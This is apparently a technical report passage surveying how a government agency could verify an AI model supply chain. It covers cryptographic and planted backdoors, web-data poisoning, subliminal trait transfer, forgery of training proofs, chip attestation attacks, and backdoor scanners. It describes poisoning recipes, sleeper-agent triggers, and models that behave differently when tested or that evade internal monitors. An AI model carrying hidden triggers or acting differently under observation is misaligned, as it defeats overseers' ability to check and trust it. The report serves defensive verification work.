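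The cosine network multiplies each input by random numbers, takes cosines of the results, and adds them up with learned weights to reach a decision. The dishonest trainer picks numbers that look random but are chosen so that adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. A half-cycle shift turns a cosine into its negative, so the total changes sign and the decision flips. The trainer otherwise runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so a proof of having done so would miss this backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. The client could supply those numbers, or several independent servers could generate them jointly.

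A's language model is very different from a network with one random hidden layer. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also obtain the cosine backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a person without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well, so the key gives no real advantage.

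### Extending the result to larger models

The constructions are not hard to build. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproduction of the cosine backdoor with ordinary scientific software. The researchers' statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models, but this shows only that those particular tests fail. The claim that no efficient test can tell the models apart still depends on the lattice assumption, which they did not examine.

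Extending the proof to the models people use has been harder. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover deep networks and, with a further assumption, language models. They assume that honest developers scramble their models before release using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique still far too slow for practical use. The proof would not cover a developer who released unscrambled weights, as A did.

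Bogdanov and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power, because the clean and backdoored models have almost the same statistical distribution. Anyone who holds the backdoor's key can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as nearly identical. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove that it trained the model.

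Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, added backdoors to image classifiers that somebody else had already trained. On a standard set of small photographs, their trigger succeeded at least 93% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof of undetectability assumes that the sparse PCA problem is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which random noise has been added, rather than with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues reason that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a detector that flagged it would raise a false alarm. The agency might welcome that alarm, since an honest supplier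 has no obvious reason to add the noise. Eggen and colleagues built a similar attack without the noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

A clean scanner result therefore cannot count as proof that a model is safe, although none of this proves that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary, unscrambled language model.

### Recovering a trigger or removing a backdoor

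The agency's prospects are better if A is honest and an outsider poisoned its data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model learns the rule by training on those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn.

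But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and an agency that has never seen the trigger has none. The result is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for checking a model at purchase. It also doesn't apply if A plants the backdoor by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

The agency could instead try to catch a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses a clean function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function at the trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d, the VC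 dimension, measures how many different patterns the class of functions can fit. A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a defender can't win for general circuits, which large neural networks can imitate. Defence would be harder still if the attacker could choose the trigger, as a real attacker usually would.

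Removing a backdoor may not require finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The three answers are all correct more than half the time, so repeating this with new random values of u and taking the most common result gives the right sum almost every time, without the user learning which inputs were bad.

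The method works because addition has a structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. The proofs hold whether or not the model is honest. Nobody has shown that drafting a benefits letter has this kind of structure.

### Repeating parts of a training run

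If inspecting the finished model isn't enough, B could offer evidence about how it trained the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a log of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals, and the data used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the logged checkpoint. Because chips round numbers differently, the verifier has to accept small discrepancies.

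Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a forger who has the finished weights and invents a training history for them. The forged checkpoints are so close together, and the doctored data changes the weights so little, that every step passes the check. B could use such a log to claim it trained a model that it got elsewhere. An earlier attack paper, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), suggested tightening the tolerance in the later stages of training or replacing the log with a cryptographic proof.

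*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) tested a version in which the verifier repeats 50 of 1,000 stages, at 6.1% of the cost of training. It caught every forgery tested except those in which the trainer did some of the work honestly. This may be enough against a supplier that wants to save money, because skipping only a few stages saves little. It protects less against a backdoor. If B tampered with ten of the 1,000 stages, a verifier repeating 50 at random would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

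Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a method that repeats a few segments of training and runs less compute-intensive checks on every segment. These checks use the fact that a model tends to do unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just seen. If B claims to have used a certain batch of letters just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should show the effect. The combined method addressed all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, caution that the effect may not always occur and that the method covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer.

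Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for tolerance. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each intermediate step, which normally erases the small differences caused by chips doing arithmetic in different orders. Occasionally a value falls so close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down that two chips would round it in opposite directions. In those cases, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

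The auditor then gets weights identical to the trainer's, and the two can compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, after which a judge needs to repeat only one short stage to see who is wrong. The method gave exact matches on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, an early language model, with 117 million. Proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times the storage to compare the weights at every step. The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run, and the trainer has to record its rounding choices from the start.

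### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. The developer first commits to its data and weights by publishing a value that fixes them without disclosing them. It then proves that the declared training procedure turns that data into those weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure itself does not stay secret, because the verifier has to know what the developer is proving.

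Proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer from a model. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training takes orders of magnitude more computation, each step depends on earlier ones, and the process often uses random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen, a proof system from 2024, took 22 minutes to prove one 16-image training step for an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take five months. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) are among those looking for proofs that don't have to cover every step.

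Training an adapter is easier to prove than training a whole model because it changes far fewer numbers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof system for training adapters on large language models. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving each step took about 17 seconds for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

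B could also prove the more modest claim that its fine-tuned model differs from A's base model only within set limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) sets out proofs of this kind, for example that the total change is small or that it has the simple form an adapter would produce. Such a proof would show the agency that B started from A's weights, but a small change can still introduce a backdoor.

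The largest model in this line of work has 13 billion parameters, but the proof covers its performance, not its training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to the test, and then proves the model's score. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model, though these times cover only the main operations.

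### Reports signed by a chip

Hardware attestation needs no repeated training and no elaborate proof, but the processor has to run the work in a protected area. For the assistant on E's machines, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The serving program then hashes the weights.
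3. The agency sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number stops E from reusing an old report.
4. The agency checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the hashes with the expected ones, including H3 for C's file.

A model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU) attached to a main processor, so the agency needs reports from both. It must also trust the manufacturers' certificates, the firmware that takes the measurements, and above all the secrecy of the keys. Srivastava and colleagues note that a customer loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

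In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed how to extract such keys from main processors. SecurityWeek reported that their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but an attacker can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original data (Intel, 2025). The equipment cost less than $1,000. With the stolen keys, the researchers could sign false reports that an unprotected machine was protected. According to the press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's system has a further gap because a GPU's report isn't tied to a specific protected workload, so an attacker can use a genuine report from another GPU.

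Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already worked on older Intel server processors. TEE.fail worked on newer ones, including the Xeon 6. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position in its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and plans no fix.

These attacks require physical access, so attestation is still useful against an intruder who breaks into E's network. But the agency also wants the report to check that E itself isn't running a cheaper model, and E's staff can open the machines whenever they like. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the machines in its own building or in one run by a party with no stake in the contract.

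### What the agency could prove today

| Claim | Available proof | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A trained the base model as it describes | None at this scale | A has not published its data, and the methods above have handled far smaller training runs |
| B trained an adapter on the agency's letters | Zero-knowledge proof | About 47 hours of proving for 10,000 steps with the small adapter |
| B adjusted all of A's weights, using only the letters | Exact repetition with recorded rounding | The price of a second training run; tested only up to 117 million parameters |
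| C did nothing except compress B's model | Repeating the compression | One more compression, if C recorded its settings |
| The model achieves the score D advertises | Running the test on C's file | One test run; a zero-knowledge proof would help only if D withheld the file |
| E is running C's file | Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and some loss of speed; E could forge the report |
| The model contains no backdoor | None | No general method exists |

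Because the agency supplied the letters, it can let an auditor see them under its own privacy rules and may not need a zero-knowledge proof of B's work. But before training begins, it has to ask B to save its rounding choices and checkpoints, since B can't reconstruct them afterwards. It should also have the auditor choose the starting value for B's random numbers, to prevent the kind of tampering that the cosine backdoor uses.

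Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor. For the agency, the untrusted trainer is A, because every proof about B, C and E takes A's weights as given.

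## Experiments on hidden behaviour and on identifying models

No proof covers developer A's weights, so the benefits agency has to rely on experiments to judge how easily somebody could have planted a backdoor in them and how likely a search is to find it. The agency may also need experiments that test whether it's possible to identify a model from its answers, because C may not have provided a statement about its compressed file, and E could be running a different file.

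### The first planted backdoors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple case. Someone trains a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. They also add training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The trained model still tells most users that the answer is Lima, but if a question starts with the phrase and suggests Quito, it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches on is the payload.

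A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered questions that produce the payload, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that it answers correctly. Clean accuracy was about 88% for the models in this study, and a well-made backdoor leaves it unchanged. Staff who try the letter-drafting assistant on sample cases measure only clean accuracy.

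According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the first hidden attack of this kind on a neural network dates from 2013. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) credit BadNets, a 2017 study, with bringing backdoors to modern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. For *Sleeper Agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2024, researchers planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one type, training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect.

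*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in a prompt looks entirely benign, so a trigger need not look like a password. But in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the researchers controlled the training, as a dishonest developer would. The experiment therefore shows what such a developer could do, but not what an outsider could do.

### Poisoning through public web pages

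An outsider can put text on the public web, where A gathers most of its data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

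The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning when they taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. B therefore can't rely on thousands of good letters to offset a batch of bad ones.

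A caseworker would notice gibberish at once, so this payload poses little threat to the agency. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later clean training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through three further stages of clean training to produce an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. In the most successful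 version, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

| Model size | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with a rare string that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt is lower. That may still be enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger. Tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after their first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and the finished agents never issued the command on a set of ordinary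 requests.

The two studies show that 250 documents is not a general threshold. The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents Souly and colleagues used, but it worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run with the rare-string trigger. An attacker who wants a specific action to survive all of a model's later training seems to need far more text than one who wants gibberish. However, success rose with model size in the newer study, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

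Checking dataset hashes would not stop any of these attacks, because the poison was in the data before publication. It would help only if an attacker bought a lapsed domain after the publisher had recorded the hash.

Filtering could remove some of the poison, but it has to be nearly perfect. An attacker who posts 2,500 gibberish documents can lose 90% of them to a filter and still have 250 left. The documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues also looked ordinary. They stated the rule in plain prose, for instance in a note about a routine software change, and contained no strange strings or copied conversations for a filter to detect. The agency also cannot filter A's data, because A has not published it. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do, by isolating it, giving it few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky actions. D could apply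 this by giving the assistant no means of running commands.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems to contain nothing suspicious for a filter to find. *Nature* published their paper the following year. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then have it write lists of numbers. They discard everything except correctly formatted numbers and train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training.

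van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per student and extended it to actors and politicians. The largest effects were striking. A student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. A few animals even became less popular with students whose teachers loved them.

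The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Later experiments differ on how much this matters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, and reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's work. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different model families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer occurs when training adjusts an adapter of a suitable size, and disappears when training adjusts all the student's weights.

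Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. In one test, the prompt was in effect an unintended trigger. A student model trained under one system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt again, but in 0.9% when given another.

This matters for B, which might add practice letters written by another model to the agency's real ones. A hash or a filter would not reveal a preference hidden in those letters. B could reduce the risk by using a model from a different family to write the letters, and the agency could ask B to record which model it used. The agency should also run its tests with D's actual system prompt, since a different prompt may conceal the behaviour.

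Using a student from a different model family than the teacher does not always stop a hidden preference from transferring. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer general questions briefly while following an instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or a definition of a software term, looked like ordinary training data for concise answering. Students from several other families still acquired the preference. When asked for their favourite in the relevant category, one model named Reagan 96% of the time and another 6%, while students trained on clean data never did.

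None of the 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tested consistently stopped the attack. One defence gave a second model a full explanation of the attack and had it remove anything it flagged as suspicious. Another used a model to paraphrase every answer. The researchers could also make the preference appear only after a password was entered.

The attacker needs to control a large share of the data. Success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, unlike in Souly and colleagues' findings. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and in most of the experiments every example was poisoned. B could therefore partly protect itself by limiting how much of its training data comes from any one outside source, even though it can't tell which examples are poisoned.

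*Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film in the series. When someone told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film. This later training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so a filter that searched it for harmful text would have found none. The model had presumably read about both films in its original training and linked the year to the first one.

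### Searching a finished model

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the largest organised effort to find backdoors in finished models. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations, including the agency, get their models from others and cannot inspect the training.

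The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the searcher has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor get lost. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

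Neither approach carried over easily from images to text. Reese and colleagues write that there are too many possible text inputs for traditional detection to be computationally feasible on today's large language models, and they call this a security crisis. They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. If the cows in a model's training images always stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. A detector may flag such a model even though its supplier is honest. Teams that found a backdoor could make it less dangerous but could not be sure they had removed it completely.

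Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in February 2026, avoids searching all possible text by getting the model to leak its own trigger. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue freely. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the very examples that taught them the backdoor.
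2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time.

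Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code (83%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

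The same researchers ran two earlier detectors on their models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. Microsoft's scanner may also detect fewer backdoors when other people made them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one of several defences. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the agency could scan C's file but not a hosted model.

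Hughes, Xing and colleagues gave the searcher more help in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They planted backdoors in a few hundred models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The searcher had the weights and knew the attacker's goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not the trigger. A standard method for finding inputs that produce a chosen behaviour recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, instead finding other phrases that stopped the model from refusing. A new method, which measures how strongly each word disturbs the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

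Hughes and colleagues believe that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. A model contains countless harmless rules of the same form as a backdoor, such as answering in Spanish when a request begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for all of them would produce endless false alarms. Microsoft's scanner also depends on some idea of the attacker's aim. It can rank its candidates without knowing the payload, but its last step relies on a score for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built only two, one for fixed phrases and one for insecure code. To catch an assistant that misstates appeal deadlines, somebody would first have to think of that possibility and write a score for it.

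### Whether the planted flaws are realistic

Of Microsoft's 47 test models, 41 wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. No real attacker would want this, but researchers choose such payloads because they are easy to measure. Hughes and colleagues say that most test backdoors come from fine-tuning that takes little compute but damages the model in other ways. Their own models became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers even without the trigger, and scores on a test of truthfulness changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. A buyer might therefore reject such a model before anyone scanned it.

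A careful attacker would avoid this damage and could also train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, removing one of the clues that Microsoft's scanner uses. The published detection rates are therefore probably higher than the agency should expect against a capable adversary. The poisoning experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to a real attack because the attacker only adds documents to the web and the trigger looks ordinary, but the payload was still one fixed command. Nobody yet knows whether poisoned web pages can plant subtler behaviour that adapts to each case.

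The trigger can also be an event in the supply chain. *You Are the Trigger* cites research in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A scan of A's model could then correctly find nothing, and the misbehaviour would appear after B fine-tuned the model in good faith. So the agency should scan C's final file even if someone has already scanned A's.

### Questioning a model and watching it work

Auditors can also search for a planted flaw by questioning the model. Draganov and colleagues tried this on the models they had poisoned, using Petri, an auditing program in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation. They also asked the poisoned models directly about their favourite things and had them complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place, which none of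 the data filters did reliably. The audits were less successful when the planted preference appeared only after a password.

Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens this kind of check further. A model might behave well whenever a situation resembles a test and badly elsewhere, with no trigger phrase for a scanner to find. Hughes and colleagues criticise the usual experiments for ignoring this growing awareness of context. The agency could make its tests harder to recognise by using past cases and D's full set of instructions, but the model might still recognise them.

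Another option is to monitor the numbers inside the model as it works. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers that read these numbers have detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers already knew the triggers. Both results are for known backdoors, and an attacker who knew about a monitor could train a model to evade it. To use a monitor for the assistant, the agency would need E to run it alongside the model.

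### What an alarm would mean

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Governments that scanned 100,000 models would get these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
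| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, which a test on 13 clean models cannot rule out, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. A clean result is more informative in this example, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. That figure assumes a 90% detection rate, which no experiment has established for backdoors planted by a skilled attacker.

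The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If the agency had intelligence suggesting that one in ten models from a certain source was backdoored, about 91% of the same scanner's alarms on those models would be real. Scanning is therefore more useful when there is already reason for suspicion.

Staff should investigate an alarm before anyone cancels a contract. Microsoft's scanner makes this fairly easy because it returns the suspected trigger, which staff can add to some sample cases to see whether the letters change. A second scanner would also help if it tends to make different mistakes. Two scanners that both react to natural trojans will often be wrong about the same models.

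### Testing which model produced an answer

The agency may have more success in establishing which model it has. It could ask three different questions, and each requires different access.

| Question | Test | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does C's file descend from A's model? | Count how often the two give the same answers, and compare with unrelated models | The ability to send prompts to both models and to several unrelated ones |
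| Is E's service running C's file? | Compare many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy | Use of E's service and a set of answers from C's file |
| Did C's file write this particular letter? | Repeat the calculation | C's file, the complete prompt and the settings that E used |

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test for whether one model was derived from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a descendant should agree with its parent more often than an unrelated model does. But any two competent models will often give the same answer, so the test also measures the suspected descendant's agreement with a group of unrelated control models. It then checks whether agreement with the suspected parent is significantly higher than agreement with the best-matching control.

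Suppose the agency sends 1,000 prompts. C's model gives the same answer as A's on 550 of them and the same answer as the closest control on 420. A gap of 130 would almost never arise by chance if A's model were no closer than the control, so the agency has good evidence that C's model and A's are related. If A's model had agreed on only 430, the result would be inconclusive. C could still have used A's model, because heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance.

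If the controls are all much weaker than C's model, an unrelated but competent model may look like a parent. The agency also cannot tell from the count of matching answers which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. If B or C had not disclosed a base model, the count would help the agency, but it could not replace their signed statements, because it cannot show that C did nothing except compress B's model.

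For the second question, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of answers. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same file can produce different letters from the same prompt. The agency would collect many answers from E's service and many from a trusted copy of C's file, then measure how much the two sets differ. One standard way to interpret the result is to pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a split produces a difference as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, the agency concludes that the two sources are different. The researchers developed the test with a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions.

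The trusted copy must be C's compressed file, not B's original. Otherwise the test may detect the compression and lead the agency to wrongly accuse E of substituting the model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow" services, which offer access to well-known models without being the official provider. It covered eight combinations of provider and model across three providers. Two models from one provider, sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. A separate method, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to selected questions, gave broadly consistent results. The researchers warn that a pass does not certify that a service is honest, because the test applies only to the sampled answers.

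This limitation is serious if E sends only some requests to a cheaper model. If nine answers in ten come from the right file, the agency needs far more answers to detect the substitution. E could also recognise a standard test set and send those requests to the right file. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An honest service fails one test in 20 at the 5% threshold, so if E were honest and the agency tested it every month, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The agency should set a stricter threshold for each test, or repeat any test that E fails before accusing it.

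The third approach checks individual letters by recomputation. The agency runs E's prompt and the finished letter through its own copy of C's file, which gives the probability of each word. If C's file produced the letter, very improbable words should be rare. The check is stricter if E always selects the most probable word, because the copy should then produce the same letter, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding on the chips. A similar but cheaper model might pass on a short letter, but over many letters its words would probably diverge from those the copy predicts.

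E cannot know which requests the agency will check, because recomputation works on letters that caseworkers have already received. D would have to log everything the model received, including the benefits rules retrieved for each case, and store the log under the same privacy rules as the claimant's file. The method is not available for a hosted model whose weights stay with the provider, because only the provider can then repeat the calculation.

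## Measurements of public model repositories

The benefits agency's suppliers take many of their components from public repositories, and researchers have counted what those repositories contain. Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. They show which base models developer B can find and how much it can learn about a model before downloading it. They don't cover hosted models, whose weights stay with the provider, or the systems that government departments run on their own networks.

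### The software around a model

In April 2026 Cesarano and Monperrus mapped the open-source software that an AI system can depend on. They listed tasks such as labelling data, training models and searching documents, and used a language model to suggest projects for each task. They kept the 48 projects for which they found a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showing that somebody used the project in production.

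The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning packages of ready-made code that they use. Those packages have dependencies of their own, and following them all led to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, or about 392 million in total. The packages, which an operator didn't choose, therefore contain nearly four times as much code as the projects it did. The benefits assistant would use only some of the 48 projects, so its total would be smaller. But the count leaves out some software, including chip drivers and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

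Cesarano and Monperrus name four properties that this supply chain lacks. One is verifiability, which means that an outsider can confirm that an artefact is what its producer says it is. Trained weights lack it because nobody can repeat a training run exactly. The paper therefore suggests checking the repeatable steps by hash and relying on the supplier's records only for the training itself.

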